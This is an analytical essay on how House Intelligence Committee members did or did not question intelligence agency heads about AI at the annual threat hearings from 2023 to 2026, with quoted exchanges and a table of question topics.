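The report's half-sentence on AI and cyber operations looks inadequate in light of later events. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that these two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The test was easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models some extra starting access, but the result supports Gabbard's "likely accelerate" better than the report's "potential".

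The report treats American leadership in AI as an advantage to protect and does not discuss American companies' models as a possible danger. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

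On 4 October President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the new Director of National Intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). If Clayton still holds both posts next spring, he will present the next assessment while also running the president's AI task force.

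## What have House committee members asked about AI, and what were they told?

At the House hearing of 12 March 2024, 21 members questioned the heads of the intelligence agencies. None of them asked about AI, though one mentioned it as a comparison in a question about biology. The hearing took place in an election year, a day after the agencies published their warnings about deepfakes, and both the ranking member and the Director had brought up generative AI before the questions began.

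The count comes from the hearing's official transcript, the House Intelligence Committee's *2024 Annual Threat Assessment* (2024), which has the same title as the written report. The count includes every member who used the term while questioning the witnesses and excludes the opening statements.

### 2023: a question written by ChatGPT

A year earlier, on 9 March 2023, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat from Illinois, had asked about AI directly. He told William Burns of the CIA that he "couldn't think of any" questions and had asked ChatGPT, then public for 14 weeks, for one. ChatGPT's question, quoted in the Daily Signal, was what the CIA was doing to monitor and reduce the risks of language models, and how it would keep malicious actors from using them to spread false information or influence public opinion.

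Burns replied with the example of spear phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message tailored to a particular person. He said a hostile intelligence service whose officers are not native English speakers could use AI to write convincing messages, and that the agencies were working on ways to detect this.

Burns did not address the second half of the question, on false information and public opinion. His reply was also hypothetical, since he began with "if you assume" and did not say that any foreign service had done this. He described only the work on detection as happening. Still, he went further than that year's written report, which did not mention generative AI. The Daily Signal presented the exchange as one of five highlights, so it may not have been the only one on AI that day.

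Jim Himes, the ranking member, presented AI in his opening statement as a race with China. In the text published by Vote Smart, he said that for the first time since the Manhattan Project, the United States was no longer the clear technological leader. He named AI, quantum computing and "biosynthesis" as fields in which the country should not settle for being "even a fast follower".

Krishnamoorthi also asked Christopher Wray, the FBI director, about TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Employees of TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, had manually pushed chosen videos to reach a set number of views, a practice called "heating". Wray said he could not rule out that they had done this on the orders of the Chinese Communist Party. The question was about Chinese control of the app and had little to do with AI, because heating lets people override the automated recommendations.

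Much of the hearing was about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants and was due to expire at the end of 2023. House Republicans told the FBI that it had a "trust" deficit with Congress and the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP warns of ‘trust’ deficit facing FBI’s FISA renewal push*. Elise Stefanik, a Republican from New York, spent her time on Hunter Biden's laptop and the FBI's search of Donald Trump's home at Mar-a-Lago.

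### 2024: plenty of warnings, no questions

All three opening speakers at the 2024 hearing mentioned AI. Mike Turner, the chair, listed it among the fields in which China was investing or acquiring and stealing intellectual property. Himes warned that this would be the first general election in the era of generative AI and said, "We need to be ready." He said the technology could produce realistic video, photos, audio and text on a scale "unimaginable just a year ago".

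Himes was also much more confident about the race with China than he had been in 2023. He now said that China could not compete with America's entrepreneurial culture and that "if we continue to innovate the way we always have, we will win". He worried about how to get that innovation into the work of the intelligence agencies and the military.

Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, told the House that states and other groups no longer needed to master a language to produce believable false content. Burns had described the same advantage in phishing a year earlier, and Haines applied it to influence operations. She called the threat "particularly potent" because more than 60 elections were due around the world that year. She also said Xi Jinping was counting on AI, robotics and high-performance computing to raise China's productivity, and was increasingly worried that the United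 States could interfere.

Himes then used most of his own questioning time on foreign interference in elections, but he did not return to AI. He asked what Americans should expect to see and cited four fake local news sites, including D.C. Weekly and the Miami Chronicle, that The New York Times had linked to Russia. Haines described Russian attacks on trust in postal voting, the use of commercial firms as go-betweens, and efforts to inflame existing disputes among Americans. Himes pressed her for more examples, and she still did not mention AI. The written report was vague about whether the agencies had seen AI-made material aimed at American voters, and this exchange was the day's best opportunity to find out.

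Wray told Himes that the FBI looks at who is behind a message and does not try to judge "what is truth or fake". It looks for foreign governments hiding behind false accounts and alerts "the right people". He made an exception for lies about where and when to vote, which can be a crime. Wray did not mention deepfakes, but by that rule a convincing fake video of a candidate would be a matter for the FBI only if a foreign government was involved or the video misled people about where or when to vote.

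The House also did not hear about AI-made videos meant to inspire lone attackers, an example Burns had given senators the day before. Jason Crow, a Democrat from Colorado, asked how terrorist groups were exploiting the war in Gaza and invited Wray to give more detail. Wray cited al-Qaeda's most specific call for attacks on the United States in about five years. Burns was also a witness, but Crow did not ask him the question.

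### What the question about biology revealed

Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, was the member who mentioned AI. She complained that neither policymakers nor intelligence officers talked about biology as urgently as they did about AI or quantum computing. She then asked what the threat was and how Congress could help, especially with finding skilled staff.

Four of the five witnesses answered. Haines said most of the expertise would stay outside the agencies, which were trying to reach it through staff exchanges, fellowships and advisory groups. Burns said the CIA's two-year-old centre for transnational and technology issues had hired a unit of officers dedicated to biotechnology. Wray spoke about protecting companies from theft.

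The fourth answer was the only one in the hearing where a witness mentioned AI by name in reply to a member. Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said the agency had a "small" team for emerging and disruptive technology. The team had "traditionally focused on AI and quantum", but had also had to take on biotechnology over the previous couple of years. Kruse described the problem as a matter of capacity and expertise.

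Kruse did not say how many people "small" meant, and other parts of the agency may work on AI too. Still, the answer is useful because it shows that a team responsible for AI had to cover a third field just as generative AI took off. A member could have followed up by asking how many analysts worked on AI and whether they could assess the newest models, but Houlahan was interested in biology and had no time left.

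### TikTok and the limits of "cannot rule out"

TikTok came up again in 2024, though whether those exchanges were about AI depends on how AI is defined. Krishnamoorthi and Mike Gallagher, a Republican from Wisconsin, had just introduced a bill to make ByteDance sell the app. Krishnamoorthi showed a poster of a message TikTok had sent to users, telling them Congress was planning a "total ban". He said the company had used location data to send the message to children, who then flooded congressional offices with calls, some of them asking what a congressman was.

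Wray would not discuss that case, but he listed three broader dangers: Chinese access to users' data, control of the recommendation algorithm, and access to users' phones. He said influence through the algorithm would be "extraordinarily difficult to detect".

A recommendation algorithm is usually a machine-learning system, so on a broad definition of AI, two members raised the subject in 2024 rather than one. But nobody in the room called it AI, and the message to users discussed in the exchange was an ordinary notification. Stefanik also asked about TikTok, but only whether a presidential campaign should have an account.

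Krishnamoorthi got Wray to agree that he could not rule out that the Communist Party had ordered the message, and Haines to agree that she could not rule out that the party would use TikTok to influence the 2024 elections. These answers carry little information, though they sound alarming, because a witness can truthfully say "cannot rule out" of something with a 2% chance or a 60% chance. The agencies have separate terms for those two likelihoods, and Krishnamoorthi could have asked which one applied.

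### What took up the time in 2024

The table shows how many of the 21 members asked about each main subject, with biotechnology and AI included for comparison. Several members asked about more than one subject.

| Subject of questions in 2024 | Members who asked | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism suspects crossing the southern border | Turner, Himes, Kelly, Garcia, Hill | 5 |
| War in Gaza | Castro, Crow, Bera, Waltz, Gomez | 5 |
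| War in Ukraine | Turner, Crow, Bera, Waltz | 4 |
| Section 702 | LaHood, Fitzpatrick, Crenshaw | 3 |
| Africa | Kelly, Plaskett, Spanberger | 3 |
| Foreign interference in US elections | Himes, Krishnamoorthi | 2 |
| TikTok | Stefanik, Krishnamoorthi | 2 |
| Biotechnology | Houlahan | 1 |
| AI | None | 0 |

Some members asked about things that had little to do with foreign threats. Two Republicans, Brad Wenstrup and Trent Kelly, pressed the FBI over its handling of a 2017 shooting at a baseball practice for Republican members of Congress. Stefanik and Michael Waltz asked about President Biden's handling of classified documents.

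The format made the shortage of time worse. The hearing began at 10:02, with opening statements and long turns by Turner and Himes lasting until about 11. The other 19 members then shared less than two hours.

No member asked about AI in the open session, though members may have discussed it in the closed session. Himes said the committee would receive a classified update on election threats the following week.

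### 2025: the Signal messages

The 2025 hearing took place on 26 March, during a scandal over a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. Senior Trump administration officials had discussed coming air strikes in Yemen in the chat and had accidentally included a journalist. The transcription company Rev titled its transcript of the hearing *Leaked War Texts Hearing Day 2*.

Rick Crawford, the new chair, began by complaining that the Signal messages had taken up most of the Senate's hearing the day before. His opening covered Ukraine, Iran, China's spying and cyberattacks, migration and the public's loss of trust in the agencies, but not AI. Himes talked about the Signal chat, the administration's friendliness towards Russia and its cuts to foreign aid. He did not mention AI either, though he had in both previous years.

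Himes also said he had found "a lot of continuity" with the previous year's assessment of critical threats. That was fair about the four main adversary states. But the new assessment no longer had the general passage on technology, and this would have been a natural moment to ask why.

André Carson, a Democrat from Indiana, asked a similar question about other missing subjects, including global health and the causes of migration. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director, replied that she had told the National Intelligence Council to "focus on the most direct and extreme threats" from states and other actors.

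Carson had not asked about technology, but Gabbard's instruction probably also explains why that passage disappeared, since an AI accident has no hostile actor behind it. Her instruction cannot explain why the next year's report left out AI in influence operations, which do have hostile actors behind them.

Himes spent his five minutes of questions on the Signal messages and on a social media post that Gabbard had shared. He read out the planned times of the strikes, then quoted ODNI's own guidance that advance warning of an American attack should be top secret. Kelly, now the vice chairman, used part of his turn to let John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, defend himself over the chat. Kelly also asked whether the agencies had lost any essential staff because of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project.

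Crawford asked about foreign encroachment in Latin America and drug enforcement. Darin LaHood, a Republican from Illinois, returned to Section 702, according to the Office of Rep. Darin LaHood's *ICYMI LaHood Questions Senior Trump Administration National Security Officials*. Other members may have asked about AI, but Gabbard's statement mentioned it only once, which gave them little to ask about.

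### 2026: the Iran war

Crawford did not mention AI by name in his prepared opening statement at the hearing of 19 March 2026, although the written report had just given it its own heading near the front. The United States was by then at war with Iran, and he began by defending President Trump's decision to attack. He then turned to Section 702, which was again about to expire, and to the agencies' work against foreign spies. He ended with Havana Syndrome, the unexplained illnesses reported by American officials abroad.

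Crawford said that foreign spying on the United States now exceeded its Cold War peak in scale and complexity. His examples included cyber break-ins at "private-sector innovators", a description that would fit American AI companies, though he did not mention them specifically.

Crawford also accused people in the agencies of breaching Intelligence Community Directive 203 in their assessment of Havana Syndrome. The directive defines terms such as "probably" and "almost certainly". His close attention to how analysts reach and word their judgements would also have been useful for the report's pages on AI.

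Gabbard made the strongest remarks about AI on the House record that day. Her statement included the warning about autonomous machines and the case of AI-assisted extortion. As in 2024, the Director gave members specific claims about AI before they began their questions. Crawford planned only one round of five-minute turns, and he expected 10 a.m. floor votes to call members away while the hearing continued.

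### Would a hearing on AI alone do better?

Section 702 came up in all four years because the law expires unless Congress renews it, and members want officials to explain in public what they would lose without it. In 2024 LaHood asked Wray what a warrant requirement would do, and Wray replied that it would "effectively gut" the FBI's ability to use the law to protect Americans. Supporters of aid to Ukraine and of the TikTok bill used their turns in the same way, but a general question about AI doesn't help anyone win an upcoming vote.

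A hearing devoted to AI would remove that competition, and Houlahan's turn suggests that it could work. In about five minutes, she got four agency heads to describe their staffing, weaknesses and sources of expertise by asking one focused question. Extra time would help only if members used it to ask about AI. Himes had much longer to discuss election interference with a witness who had just warned about generative AI, but he learned nothing about the technology because he did not ask.

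A week before the 2023 threats hearing, the committee heard from foreign policy specialists, including Richard Haass of the Council on Foreign Relations. Such experts can speak more freely than officials and may know more about AI, but they cannot tell the public what the intelligence agencies have found. The officials who can do that testify together in public at the annual hearing, so even one well-prepared question there could be more useful than a longer session with other witnesses.
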